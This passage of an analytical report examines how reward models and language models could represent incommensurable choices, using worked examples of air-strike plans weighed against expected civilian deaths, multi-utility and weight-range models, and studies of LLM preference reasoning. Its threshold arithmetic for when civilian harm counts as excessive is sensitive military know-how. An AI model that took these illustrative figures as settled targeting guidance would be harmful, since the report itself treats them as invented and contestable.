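A developer could reply that the spread stands for a range of acceptable weights, not a range of possible truths, and the arithmetic could stay the same. But labels that record only which option won can't show whether this interpretation is right. Entropy, a common measure of how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, has the same limitation because it can be high when the options are equal, when the model is uncertain, or when the options are incommensurable.

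### What a richer representation exposes

Another possible remedy is to give the reward model more detail about each option. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that this reduces one kind of error but increases another.

A typical reward model first turns each option into a list of numbers, called its representation or embedding, and then calculates a score from the list. Two options with the same list must get the same score. Dong and colleagues compare the model's loss with the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve if it knew the true percentage for every pair. They prove that the excess is exactly the sum of two parts:

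excess loss = average of D(*p*, *p̃*) + average of D(*p̃*, *q*)

Here *p* is the true percentage for a pair, *p̃* is the average percentage over all the pairs that share its representation, and *q* is the model's prediction. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability approximates another. The first part, the embedding loss, comes from treating different options as the same, and the second, the agreement cost, comes from reducing the remaining differences to single scores.

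In their example, people prefer the first of three responses to the second two-thirds of the time, the second to the third two-thirds of the time, and the third to the first two-thirds of the time. A coarse representation might give the first and third responses the same list, so the model wrongly predicts an even split between them. A finer one distinguishes all three, but no scores fit these preferences. Each two-thirds preference requires a score gap of log 2, about 0.69, so the three gaps would add up to about 2.08, but the gaps around any circle of options must add up to zero.

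The planning staff's plans have the same problem, even though the majority preferences don't form a cycle. The 95% preference for A+ over A requires a score gap of about 2.94, and the two even splits require gaps of zero. If the representation ignores a difference of one death, A+ and A get the same score, the embedding loss averages about 0.16 per pair, and the agreement cost is zero. The scores can conflict with the experts' judgments only if the representation registers the difference, in which case the embedding loss vanishes and the agreement cost is about 0.07.

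Dong and colleagues tested the result on artificial data with several types of annotator, some with circular preferences, and on three real datasets: ratings of jokes, rankings of types of sushi, and human judgments of chatbot conversations. As the representations became more detailed, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Training the representation and the scores together did not reliably find that level. When Dong and colleagues repeatedly refitted the rewards on the artificial data and shifted the responses towards higher-scoring ones, the total excess loss grew over ten rounds.

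It is a little puzzling that total loss increased at intermediate levels of detail in the experiments. A representation that keeps all the information in a coarser one can reproduce the coarser model's scores, so its lowest possible total loss can't be higher. In the three-plan example, the total falls from 0.16 to 0.07. The increases therefore probably come from how the scores were fitted or restricted, and they are a weak reason to hide information from a reward model.

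The decomposition is more useful as a diagnosis. A developer who found a high agreement cost could conclude that the single score is the problem and that a better representation won't fix it, but not why the single score fails. Dong and colleagues assume that every annotator has a complete set of scores plus some random noise, so in their model the conflicts come entirely from pooling people who disagree. But incommensurable plans can produce the same cost even if every expert gives the same answers.

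### Choices that reveal a missing preference

Economists usually infer preferences from choices. Danan, in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, observes that this is straightforward only if preferences are complete. Someone who takes A when offered A or B may have had no preference between them. But Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, show that choices from several different menus may let an observer distinguish someone who is indifferent from someone who is indecisive, the economists' term for a person who neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them.

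They do this by relaxing a consistency rule called the weak axiom of revealed preference. Suppose officers may mark every plan they would be willing to choose. Under the rule, an officer who marks A when B is available must also mark A on any other menu where A is available and the officer marks B.

Suppose an officer marks both A and B when they are the only plans, but only A+ and B when all three are available. The officer drops A because A+ is the same strike with one fewer death, while B is still acceptable. This breaks the rule, but it is hardly irrational. An officer who thought A and B were equally good would have marked only A+. This is the small-improvement test applied to choices, and the officer doesn't need to have heard of incommensurability. The test works only if the menus include A+, because both officers would mark A and B if those were the only plans.

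Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, tried a similar approach in a laboratory. The 273 participants chose from 50 menus of pairs of £10 gift cards and could select as many options as they liked from each. Some participants always had to choose something, while others could put off a choice for a small cost, although waiting brought no new information. Someone who is indifferent between two options can select both at no cost, whereas someone who can't compare them has a reason to pay to wait.

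Gerasimou then checked which model of choice best fitted each person. Ordinary complete preferences fitted 34% best, and stable but incomplete preferences fitted 22%. Nearly two-thirds of the second group, or about 40 people, showed indifference between some options and indecisiveness between others. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) reports that some people departed from standard rationality mainly by putting off some choices, and that incomplete preferences explained most of them better than the standard model did.

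This is good evidence that ordinary people's choices can separate indifference from indecisiveness. But those choices were about gift cards, and officers might put off choosing between air strikes for other reasons. They might think both attacks are unlawful, or not want to be responsible for either. An experimenter should therefore first ask the officers whether each attack is lawful, and make clear that their answers will not lead to a real strike.

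Asking whether an officer would let a coin decide is a weaker test. An officer who thinks the plans are equal has no reason to object, but one who finds them incommensurable might also agree, to end the matter or because a coin toss seems fair. The experimenter would learn more by improving one plan slightly and asking whether the officer still wants to toss the coin.

Three follow-up questions could separate the four causes fairly well:

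| Cause of the even split | Second answer, a month later | Choice between A+ and B | Offer of more intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good | May change | A+ | Of no use |
| Unsure | May change | Probably still unsure | Welcome, and may settle it |
| Disagreement | Usually the same | Usually the same plan as before | Of little use |
| Incommensurable | May change | Still neither | Of no use |

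### Whether experts can tell incommensurability from uncertainty

The simplest method would be to let people answer "incommensurable". Wang doubts that this would work on a large scale. The label is useful only if respondents can reliably tell incommensurability from uncertainty and indifference, which takes careful conceptual work that most people have never done. It might be possible to train a small group of experts to do this, but Wang objects that the experts would not represent everyone else.

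The part of this objection about indifference seems answerable, because Gerasimou's participants never had to define anything, but the part about uncertainty is harder to answer. Gerasimou suggests that policymakers could try to inform an indecisive public, which implies that some indecisiveness is just doubt. The participants who paid to wait were not expecting new facts about the gift cards, but they may still have been unsure of their own tastes.

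An interviewer could test for this kind of doubt directly. When an officer can't rank plans A and B, the interviewer asks what further fact would help. If the officer wants to know how long the depot's fuel would last, the interviewer asks for a ranking supposing it would last two weeks, and then supposing two months. If the officer can rank the plans in both cases, the problem was a missing fact. If the officer runs out of questions and still can't rank them, ordinary uncertainty is no longer a good explanation. But no interview could rule out some philosophers' view that the officer might still be missing a moral truth that no intelligence report could supply.

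Interviews like this would be too slow for a general chatbot trained on millions of comparisons, but a study of proportionality might need only a few hundred officers and lawyers. These experts are also better prepared than most people to separate missing facts from difficult comparisons, since they already estimate an attack's likely harm before they judge whether it would be excessive. Wang's worry about representation is also weaker here, because the law leaves this judgment to those who plan or decide upon an attack. It still applies, though, because the civilians who bear the harm might weigh it differently.

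The labels don't have to be perfect, because repeated pairs and small-improvement tests would show a developer roughly how often people misuse the "incommensurable" answer and which labels are stable enough to keep.

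## Reward models that use several numbers or a range of weights

Suppose a developer asks experts to compare many pairs of attacks and keeps their "neither, and not equal" answers. A reward model with one score per attack can't reproduce those answers, because it always scores one attack higher or both the same. A model with several scores can, if it counts one attack as better only when the scores agree.

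### What replaces a single score

In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory for people who leave some options unranked. Each option still gets one score, and a preferred option always has the higher score, but a higher score doesn't imply a preference. For the planning staff's three plans, scores of 2 for A+, 1.5 for B and 1 for A would qualify. These scores are consistent with the experts' rankings but don't show which rankings the experts actually made. In a 1964 correction published under the same title, Aumann reported that one of the theorems was false as stated. It holds under stronger conditions, for example if a finite number of linear functions defines the preferences.

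In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001) dropped completeness and kept von Neumann and Morgenstern's other axioms, with a suitable version of continuity. They proved that a set of scoring functions can then represent a person's preferences. One gamble is at least as good as another exactly when its average score is at least as high under every function in the set. If the functions disagree about which gamble is better, the person has no preference between the two gambles. Economists call this a multi-utility representation.

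For a finite list of options without gambles, the result is easy to prove. Give each option X on the list its own function, which scores 1 for every option at least as good as X and 0 for the rest. For the three plans, this gives:

| | Function for A | Function for A+ | Function for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A+ scores at least as high as A in every column and higher in one, so it is better. B scores higher than each of the others in one column and lower in at least one, so it is unranked against both. The proof assumes transitivity but not completeness. Adding up each row gives the single score from the earlier proof about complete preferences. A+ gets 2 and B gets 1, and these totals no longer show that B scored higher in one column.

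*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) distinguishes indecisiveness in tastes, which a set of utility functions represents, from indecisiveness in beliefs, which calls for a set of probabilities instead. An officer who can't rank A and B because nobody knows how much fuel is in the depot is indecisive in beliefs. A developer who represented this with several utility functions would be treating missing intelligence as indecision about values.

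Engineers have used rewards with several numbers for over a decade. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) explain in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that a system of this kind receives a list of rewards, one for each objective, and that the lists alone don't fully rank its possible policies. Most methods therefore assume a function that turns each list into one number, often a weighted sum. If nobody knows the right function in advance, the system can learn many policies, each best under different weights, and users can choose among them. Developers have applied this approach to language models with separate rewards for qualities such as factual accuracy and relevance, in one case with 19 objectives. But choosing the weights restores a complete ranking, so these methods mostly postpone the comparison between objectives and leave it to someone else.

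### Four answers and several scores

Drago and colleagues instead try to learn the separate scores from comparisons in which the expert may decline to rank the options. The expert sees two options and says that the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. "Incomparable" means that none of the other three answers holds, which is what this report means by "incommensurable". They assume that experts give this answer because the objectives conflict, not because the question was unclear or the data incomplete.

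Suppose each option has two scores. Let *a* be the first option's lead on one score and *b* its lead on the other, with a negative number if it is behind. The model gives each answer a number of points:

- First is better: (*a* + *b*) / 2
- Second is better: −(*a* + *b*) / 2
- Equally good: α
- Incomparable: γ × |*a* − *b*| / √2 + β

The chance of each answer is *e* raised to its points, divided by the sum of that quantity over all four answers. A large lead on both scores favours "better". A large lead on one and a large deficit on the other cancel out in the first two lines but add up in the last, which favours "incomparable". The settings α and β reflect how readily the expert gives the last two answers, and γ reflects how strongly the expert reacts to conflict between the scores. With more than two scores, the model replaces |*a* − *b*| / √2 with the standard deviation of the leads, multiplied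 by the square root of the number of scores. With one score and no "incomparable" answer, it becomes Davidson's tie model. If ties are also removed, it becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

The planning staff's plans show how this works. Give each plan one score for military advantage and another for minus its expected deaths: (8, −6) for A, (8, −5) for A+ and (3, −1) for B. The advantage scores are invented. Multiply everything by ten, so that one death is a clear difference, and set α to 1, β to 0 and γ to about 0.24. The model then predicts:

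| Comparison | First is better | Second is better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ and A | 95% | under 0.1% | 2% | 3% |
| A and B | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |
| A+ and B | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

These match the experts' judgments on all three pairs, which no scalar scores could do. The model also handles plan A++, the strike on the command post with four expected deaths, where the tie models failed. It gives a 95% chance that experts prefer A++ to A+, and a 97% chance that they call A++ and B incomparable. Unlike in the tie models, two options can be incomparable in this model without being close.

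Some psychological research supports basing this answer on conflict. Drago and colleagues cite Tversky and Shafir's finding that people put off decisions more often when the options conflict more. But they also cite a study by Dhar in which people put off decisions when the options were similarly attractive, so a developer who treated every delay as "incomparable" would confuse conflicting options with similarly attractive ones.

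### Why the loss cannot be convex

Training is easiest when the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, because a method that always moves downhill then reaches the lowest point. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the difference between two scores. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with two or more scores can have a convex loss for all four answers if it also behaves sensibly in three cases: "better" must be the most likely answer when one option is far ahead on every score, "equally good" when the scores are the same, and "incomparable" when each option is far ahead on some score.

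The proof considers pairs in which one option leads by *x* on advantage and trails by *x* on lives. As *x* runs from very negative to very positive, the conflict starts out severe, disappears at zero and becomes severe again in the other direction. A convex loss that levels off in one direction can never rise in that direction, and if it levels off in both, it must be flat. Assume, then, that all four losses are convex:

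1. "Incomparable" is the likeliest of four answers at both extremes, so its probability there is above one quarter and its loss levels off in both directions. Its loss is therefore flat, and its probability is the same number *p* everywhere.
2. At *x* = 0, "equally good" is the likeliest answer, so its probability there is above *p*. The two can't add up to more than 1, so *p* is below one half.
3. "Equally good" must fall to zero at both extremes. If it levelled off above zero at one of them, its loss could not rise on the way there, so its probability would end up at least as high as at *x* = 0. It would then beat "incomparable" at the extreme.
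4. The two "better" answers therefore share the remaining 1 − *p* at each extreme. Neither can exceed *p*, so each keeps at least 1 − 2*p*, which is above zero. Their losses level off in both directions too, so they are also flat.
5. Three of the probabilities never change, so the fourth can't either. "Equally good" is zero at the extremes, so it is also zero at *x* = 0, where it was supposed to be the likeliest answer.

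The difficulty is that an expert who calls plans A and B incomparable doesn't say which plan is ahead on which score. The label fits equally well whether the model scores A higher on advantage and B higher on lives, or the reverse. It fits badly halfway between, where the plans have the same scores. The loss therefore has two minima separated by a region of higher loss, and training can settle in the wrong minimum.

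Drago and colleagues calculate how much this could increase the model's error. If training finds the best possible fit, their upper bound on the error shrinks towards zero as experts label more pairs. If training only finds a local minimum, the bound includes an extra term that grows with the share of incomparable pairs and doesn't shrink with more data. For two scores, they give a procedure that finds the best possible fit by solving a limited number of convex problems. It is an open question whether an efficient procedure exists for three.

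This seems a fairly mild obstacle in practice. Reward models are usually large neural networks. Even with a single score, their losses are not convex in the networks' internal settings, yet training still works well enough. The proof matters more to someone who wants a guarantee, as an armed force might.

### What the labels reveal about the scores

Even a perfect fit doesn't fully determine the separate scores. The labels fix the total of each option's scores, apart from a constant that applies to every option. But the model always multiplies the conflict between the scores by γ, so halving the conflict and doubling γ changes no prediction. Halving the conflict while keeping the totals the same turns A's scores from (8, −6) into (4.5, −2.5), A+'s from (8, −5) into (4.75, −1.75) and B's from (3, −1) into (2, 0). Saving one life now raises the supposed military advantage of attacking the command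 post from 4.5 to 4.75. A developer who assumed that the first number measured military advantage would be wrong, even though the model would predict every label correctly.

With two scores, the only other ambiguity is which score is which, and a developer could settle that by looking at a few plans. With three or more, infinitely many different sets of scores predict the same labels. When Drago and colleagues use the recovered scores to look for good policies, their guarantees are weaker with three scores and become vacuous with more than three. They suspect four possible answers don't contain enough information to separate many objectives.

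They also assume that the developer knows how many scores there are. They say this only requires knowing which criteria the expert should consider, such as speed and safety in driving. The criteria are less obvious for proportionality. Civilian deaths, civilian injuries, damage to civilian objects and military advantage already make four scores, which is more than the guarantees cover, and officers disagree about which advantages count. A developer could try different numbers of scores and keep the one that best predicts new labels, but finding the smallest number that fits a given set of rankings is computationally very hard in general.

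A plan normally comes with an estimate of expected deaths, so a model trained on proportionality judgments doesn't have to learn that score from the labels. If officers also compared the targets by military advantage alone, the developer would have separate evidence about deaths and military advantage, and could use the "incomparable" answers to learn how officers combine the two.

### An attack that no expert would defend

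A developer with separate scores still needs a rule for using them. The usual rule is Pareto dominance, under which one option is better than another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. This rule gives the right answers for the three plans. A+ dominates A because it has the same advantage and one fewer death. Neither A nor A+ dominates B or is dominated by it, because both have more advantage and more deaths than B.

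Suppose plan C destroys one truck and is expected to kill 100 civilians. It scores (0.1, −100), and holding fire scores (0, 0). C is slightly better on advantage and far worse on lives, so neither option dominates the other. Every expert would call C excessive, but Pareto dominance does not rank it below holding fire. The same is true of any attack that achieves some advantage, however many civilians it is expected to kill. A reward model that relied on Pareto dominance alone would therefore lead to the critics' conclusion that no attack is ever excessive.

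Drago and colleagues' formula for predicting labels mostly avoids this problem. With two scores and any γ below about 0.70, the most likely label it predicts for C is that holding fire is better. The problem returns if the developer applies Pareto dominance to the learned scores.

Wang argues more generally that Pareto methods can't identify incommensurability. If the options are preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, both are Pareto optimal because only the second includes cake, yet nobody finds the choice hard. Pareto optimality also doesn't distinguish incommensurable options from equal ones. One person might value three apples and four oranges exactly as much as one apple and seven oranges, while another finds the two bundles incommensurable. Each bundle has more of one fruit, so a Pareto method gives the same result for both people.

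The argument is convincing because having several objectives doesn't settle how any two options compare. Wang adds that no later step in the usual methods can recover the difference, since the next step is normally a weighted sum, which ranks every option. Wang's claim seems right about the standard methods but too strong for a model trained on four answers, which can at least predict whether experts will say "equal" or "incomparable". Wang grants that such prediction is possible in principle, but doubts that enough people could label the pairs reliably.

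Wang argues that this failure matters because a system that never identifies a choice as hard is misaligned with experts who agree that no single set of weights is correct. Wang adds that people may distrust such a system, as we might distrust someone who sent a young man to war, away from a mother who depended on him, without finding the choice difficult.

### Replacing dominance with a range of weights

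Pareto dominance fails on plan C because it allows any exchange rate between advantage and lives, including one at which a truck is worth more than 100 people. The natural repair is to rule out absurd rates. Let *w* be the number of deaths that one point of military advantage can justify, and give each attack the score

*w* × advantage − expected deaths

Holding fire scores zero for every *w*. Suppose the acceptable weights run from 0.5 to 2. One attack is better than another only if it scores higher at every weight in that range. An attack is excessive only if its score is negative at every weight, and clearly not excessive if its score is positive at every weight. Each score changes steadily with *w*, so checking 0.5 and 2 is enough.

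| Plan | Score at *w* = 0.5 | Score at *w* = 2 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: command post, 6 deaths | −2 | 10 | Undetermined |
| A+: command post, 5 deaths | −1 | 11 | Undetermined |
| B: fuel depot, 1 death | 0.5 | 5 | Not excessive |
| C: one truck, 100 deaths | −99.95 | −99.8 | Excessive |

The model now classes C as excessive, as it should. A+ scores one point higher than A at every weight. B scores higher than both at the low end of the range and lower than both at the high end, so it stays unranked against each. With the same range, a strike on the command post is unranked against B for every death toll from four to eleven, a pattern the tie models could not fit.

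The developer has to compare the plans' scores at each weight. If the developer kept only the lowest and highest score for each plan, A's interval would be −2 to 10 and A+'s would be −1 to 11. Those intervals overlap almost completely, so the plans would look unranked although A+ is plainly better. This gives some support to Chang's claim that an interval for each option is not enough to represent parity. Using the set of weights avoids this problem because each comparison applies the same weight to every plan.

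The repair is also closer to Drago and colleagues' formula than it looks. Leaving α and β aside, a γ of about 0.24, the value used for the three plans above, makes "incomparable" the most likely answer in exactly the cases that weights from 0.5 to 2 leave unranked. A larger γ corresponds to a wider range. So the developer could estimate the range from experts' labels instead of inventing it. If the inputs include each plan's advantage and expected deaths, the labels determine both ends of the range, though not the separate scores.

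A range fitted to choices between attacks may still be wrong for deciding whether an attack is excessive. An officer could refuse to rank A against B over a wide range of weights but have a fairly definite view of when harm becomes excessive. The example uses one range for both questions to keep the arithmetic simple. A real developer would need verdicts on single attacks in order to fit the legal limit, and might end up with a separate range for each question.

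### Objections to the range

The most serious worry is who sets the range. The verdict "excessive" depends only on the range's upper end, the weight most favourable to the attacker. With an upper end of 2, the model classifies a strike on the command post, worth eight points, as excessive only if it causes more than 16 deaths. If an army raised the upper end to 20, the threshold would rise to 160 deaths, and the calculations would look just as careful.

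Letting the experts decide doesn't fully solve this problem. One officer in the survey by Statman and colleagues would have accepted a million deaths for the headquarters. If the range had to include every officer's weight, a strike on that headquarters would count as excessive only if it was expected to kill more than a million people. Someone has to exclude such answers, and the law's "reasonable military commander" standard is an attempt to define which ones. Deciding which to exclude requires a judgment about what officers ought to accept, which a developer can't get from the labels alone.

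Pooling the labels also makes it unclear whether a combined range from 0.5 to 2 reflects disagreement between officers or a range within each officer's judgments. The developer should therefore fit a range for each officer before combining the ranges, and report how far they overlap.

It is also hard to see why the range should have sharp edges. With an upper end of 2, the strike on the command post is undetermined at 16 expected deaths and excessive at 17. With an upper end of 2.2, 17 deaths would be undetermined too, and probably nothing in the experts' judgments supports one figure over the other. If "excessive" is vague, "acceptable weight" is probably vague as well. Even if the range had a sharp edge, labels might not locate it precisely. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) had people decide which of two patients should receive a kidney, repeating choices with the same relevant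 features on ten occasions over two weeks, and found that their answers were unstable. An officer might well call the same strike near the edge excessive one day and undetermined another.

In Drago and colleagues' formula, the chance of each answer changes gradually, so the boundaries between answers are less sharp. But those chances reflect how often experts give each answer, and the developer must still decide at what percentage the system should say "excessive". A better defence of using a range is that a misplaced boundary does less damage than it would with a single weight. A scalar model with *w* = 1 switches from a positive score to a negative one when expected deaths for the command post rise from seven to nine. With a range, the same small error turns "excessive" into "undetermined", and the system can still refer the case to a person. Broome accepted one sharp boundary in his own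 theory as the lesser evil, and a developer can reasonably do the same, as long as no one treats the exact figure as a discovered fact.

Finally, a critic might say that scoring military advantage at all concedes that it is commensurable with civilian harm. Giving the command post 8 points and the fuel depot 3 does imply that the command post is worth two and two-thirds times as much, when officers may only be willing to say that it is worth more. Guisández Gómez's formula had the same weakness, and using a range of weights doesn't fix it.

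The developer can relax this assumption by letting the advantage scores vary too. One function might give the command post 6 points and another 11, as long as each function uses the same figure for A and A+. The larger set of functions would leave more pairs unranked, but every function would still rank A+ above A. The model still depends on the claim that some exchange rates are unacceptable. Anyone who thinks that civilian harm and military advantage are never comparable will reject that claim, but they would also have to deny that C is excessive. The model therefore assumes that harm and advantage are comparable in clear cases, which is already the more plausible view, without assuming that one exchange rate is correct.

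Every weight ranks plan A above plan B, below it or equal to it. Someone could therefore read the model as Broome reads vagueness and say that either one plan is better or they are equal, though nothing settles which. Raz would deny that one must be better or the two equal. The arithmetic is the same on either view, so labels can't show which is right.

### An ensemble that has to be unanimous

Wang's own proposal is very similar to a range of weights. It builds on Rabinowicz's idea of permissible preferences, which Rabinowicz and the philosopher Alan Hájek illustrate by comparing an undecided person to a jury in which each juror holds one permissible ranking. Wang suggests building an AI system that contains many scalar reward models, each with slightly different weights on the same objectives. If all the models score one option higher, the system prefers it. If they all score the options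 as equal, it is indifferent. If their rankings differ, it identifies the choice as hard. A small improvement to one option usually won't make every model rank it higher, so the system passes the small-improvement test.

Most machine-learning ensembles take a vote or an average because their designers want the most accurate answer. A majority vote would be useless here because it would discard the information that the choice was hard. For example, with three models at weights of 0.5, 1.5 and 2, A would simply beat B by two votes to one.

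Wang distinguishes the proposal from robust optimisation, an established method for making decisions when the weights are uncertain. Robust optimisation uses continuous ranges, whereas the ensemble uses separate, precise sets of weights. This difference matters little for the staff's plans, because two reward models with weights of 0.5 and 2 give the same verdicts as the whole range. More importantly, robust optimisation assumes that one set of weights is correct but unknown, while Wang assumes that none is correct. If Wang is right, further research would not narrow the range.

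For that reason, a developer could easily build the wrong ensemble. A common method is to train several copies of a model on the same data from different random starting points. These copies disagree mostly where data are scarce and agree more as labels accumulate, so their disagreement over A and B would be a sign of doubt. To follow Wang's proposal, the developer has to choose the weights deliberately or learn them from experts who could say that neither plan was better.

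The ensemble also seems unable to represent two different attacks as equally good. If one weight makes a strike on a bridge exactly as good as a strike on a depot, a slightly different weight will usually break the tie. Only plans with the same advantage and the same expected deaths tie at every weight. This may be acceptable, since exact equality between very different attacks is probably rare, but the ensemble would have to classify such attacks as incommensurable even when an expert judged them about equal. Drago and colleagues' formula handles such cases better because it has a separate setting for "equally good".

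Wang explores the ensemble conceptually and doesn't test whether it would work. The ensemble would be slower and more expensive than a single model. Even if it correctly identified hard choices, the system would still need a way to handle them, which Wang treats as a separate problem.

### What researchers have tested

Nobody appears to have tested any of these models on experts' judgments of proportionality. Drago and colleagues tested theirs on a simulated expert in a five-by-five grid, where an agent could head for a target cell or stay near the top row. The simulated expert followed their formula exactly and gave 5,000 answers in each of ten runs. With two objectives, the model recovered both quite well. When they added a third, avoiding obstacles, part of the penalty for obstacles showed up in the other two scores, as their theory predicted. The experiment is a useful check on the mathematics,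 but it can't show whether people's "incomparable" answers follow the formula. Drago and colleagues leave experts who don't fit the model to future work.

Benavoli and colleagues discuss a related approach in which a person may keep both options and a model infers the conflicting utilities behind the choice. The experiments on their AI assistant also used artificial preferences, with 1,000 simulated cases of 30 noisy choices each. Vamplew and colleagues say the lack of suitable human feedback is a significant obstacle to the whole field. The best dataset they mention, PRISM, records separate ratings for qualities such as factuality and safety, and how much each person cares about them. But it is entirely in English, its participants were online workers, and it concerns chatbots.

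The closest studies that use human judgments are about allocating kidneys. *Indecision Modeling* asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, given each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents, and let them decline to choose. The stakes are as serious as in proportionality judgments, and the considerations are as different in kind. However, the participants were not experts, and the researchers did not separate incommensurability from other reasons for indecision.

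Interviews suggest that this separation matters. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while explaining their reasons, and four others wanted more information that they said might change their answer. If they had been able to mark these pairs "incomparable" and had done so, a model trained on the labels would have learned a range of weights from people who were still making up their minds or missing a fact.

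A first test on officers could be small. A researcher could collect the four answers from each officer on a few dozen pairs, fit a scalar model, a tie model and a range of weights, and then ask about new pairs. If an officer's range is 0.5 to 2, the officer should start to prefer the command-post strike to B when its expected deaths fall from four to three, and should prefer B once they reach twelve. A tie model would predict those switches at different numbers of deaths, so the researcher could tell fairly quickly from the officer's answers which model was wrong.

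## Whether language models recognise comparisons that have no answer

A reward model with one score per plan can't leave two plans unranked, but a language model trained on its scores can still write "neither plan is better, and they are not equal". Wang accepts this, and so doesn't directly apply to language models the argument that optimisers can't identify incommensurability. A commander asking for advice needs the model to write that sentence in the right cases. Several experiments suggest that models are unreliable at this, although none tests quite the judgment that proportionality requires.

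### Rankings that the stated facts leave open

In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS 120B a set of preferences and asked what followed from them. Each model answered every type of question 30 times. (Xiyuan Wang, who co-wrote this paper, is not the Wang who proposed the ensemble of reward models.)

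Suppose someone likes sushi best, then burgers, then jambalaya, then tiramisu. Would they prefer a meal of sushi and tiramisu, or one of burgers and jambalaya? The correct answer is that there isn't enough information, because the first meal contains both their favourite and least favourite dishes, and the ranking doesn't determine how they would trade one off against the other. The ranking does determine that they would prefer sushi and jambalaya to burgers and tiramisu, because the first meal is better dish by dish.

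When one bundle was better item by item, the models were almost always right. When neither was, and the items came from a complete ranking of 50, GPT-5.2 recognised that the comparison had no answer 17% of the time and the other three models never did. At least 83% of each model's answers in these cases favoured the bundle with the single best item. The models did this even when one well-liked item was compared with 20 lesser ones.

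The meal with sushi might be a reasonable guess in ordinary conversation, but the models rarely presented it as one, stating the rule as an assumption in at most 17% of their answers. Letting them write and run code did not help, because they built the same rule into their programs.

A natural remedy is to offer "there is not enough information to decide" as an answer. Hosseini and colleagues tried this with lists of up to 150 comparisons among 100 items, where one item ranks above another only if a chain of stated comparisons links them. On the longest lists, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recognised an unlinked pair when it answered in its own words. With the extra option, all four models were nearly perfect on unlinked pairs. But Claude also chose it for some linked pairs, and its accuracy on those pairs fell from 100% to 33%.

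GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS had a different problem. They recognised unlinked pairs without prompting, but on the longest lists they found a nine-item chain only 17% and 23% of the time, respectively. They seem to have stopped searching too early, so some of their correct "no answer" verdicts were probably luck. Scoring only the unanswerable questions would have revealed neither problem.

These experiments test reasoning about stated preferences, not value judgment. Hosseini and colleagues call the unlinked pairs incomparable, but the diner may know which meal they prefer and not have said so. An officer who finds the command-post strike (A) and the fuel-depot strike (B) incommensurable is not missing a fact of that kind. A model could score perfectly on these experiments by detecting that a preference hasn't been stated, and still make up a ranking when given all the relevant information about both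 plans.

Stronger models released since then may make fewer of these mistakes. The shortcut is still worth checking for, because a model that ranks meals by their best dish might also rank attacks by a single consideration, such as the value of the target, and present that ranking as if it followed from the briefing.

### Choosing between patients and between values

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing value judgment. Language models were asked which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and their answers were compared with people's. The models mostly agreed with people when one patient was better placed on every attribute, but differed more when the attributes conflicted. Some based every choice on a single attribute. Two DeepSeek models, for example, always chose the younger patient, regardless of the patients' health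 or drinking habits.

When the researchers added "flip a coin" as an answer, people used it across most cases and the models hardly ever did. Other wordings, such as "both patients are too similar" and "I need more information", made little difference. Willingness to flip a coin is only weak evidence of incommensurability, but a model that almost never declines to choose is unlikely to be identifying the pairs that people find hard.

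Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, some of whom had chosen to flip the coin. The models learned to flip it too, but over 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. This test may be a little unfair, because the models' inputs described the patients but not the person deciding, and people differ in when they flip the coin. The best of the four correctly predicted about 66% of decisions, roughly the same as a simple statistical model trained on the same data.

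Other models decline to choose very often. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed "equal preference" and "depends" as answers. Depending on the model, between 48% and 100% of the answers were one of these two. "Depends" seems a sensible reply to a question about truthfulness and privacy in general, because the question gives no specific options to compare. More strikingly, some models also answered this way about specific dilemmas. Variants of one small Mistral model did so nearly every time, while Llama models mostly picked a side.

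Whether a model seems decisive therefore depends heavily on the model and the answers it may choose from. None of these sets of answers included "neither, and not equal", so even a model that declined every comparison would not have shown that it could recognise incommensurability.

### Utilities fitted to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, allowed models fewer answers but drew a much bolder conclusion. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Each model had to say which it would prefer by answering only "A" or "B". They concluded that language models have coherent value systems, and that the coherence grows with scale.

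They fitted a bell curve of possible utilities to each outcome, with an average μ and a spread σ. The model's predicted choices are then

chance of choosing X over Y = Φ((μ_X − μ_Y) / √(σ_X² + σ_Y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50% and 1.64 into 95%. These utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Larger models were also more decisive, and fewer than 1% of the triples sampled from the largest models' choices formed a cycle, in which the model prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

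Mazeika and colleagues use decisiveness as a proxy for completeness, but a person can have either without the other. Someone who is indifferent between all 500 outcomes has complete preferences but is not decisive, while someone who always picks firmly when told to pick may have no preference behind some of the choices. With only two permitted answers, a model cannot show a gap in its preferences. Mahajan and colleagues make this criticism of forced-choice studies in general, arguing that the format merges strength of preference, indifference and uncertainty into a single result.

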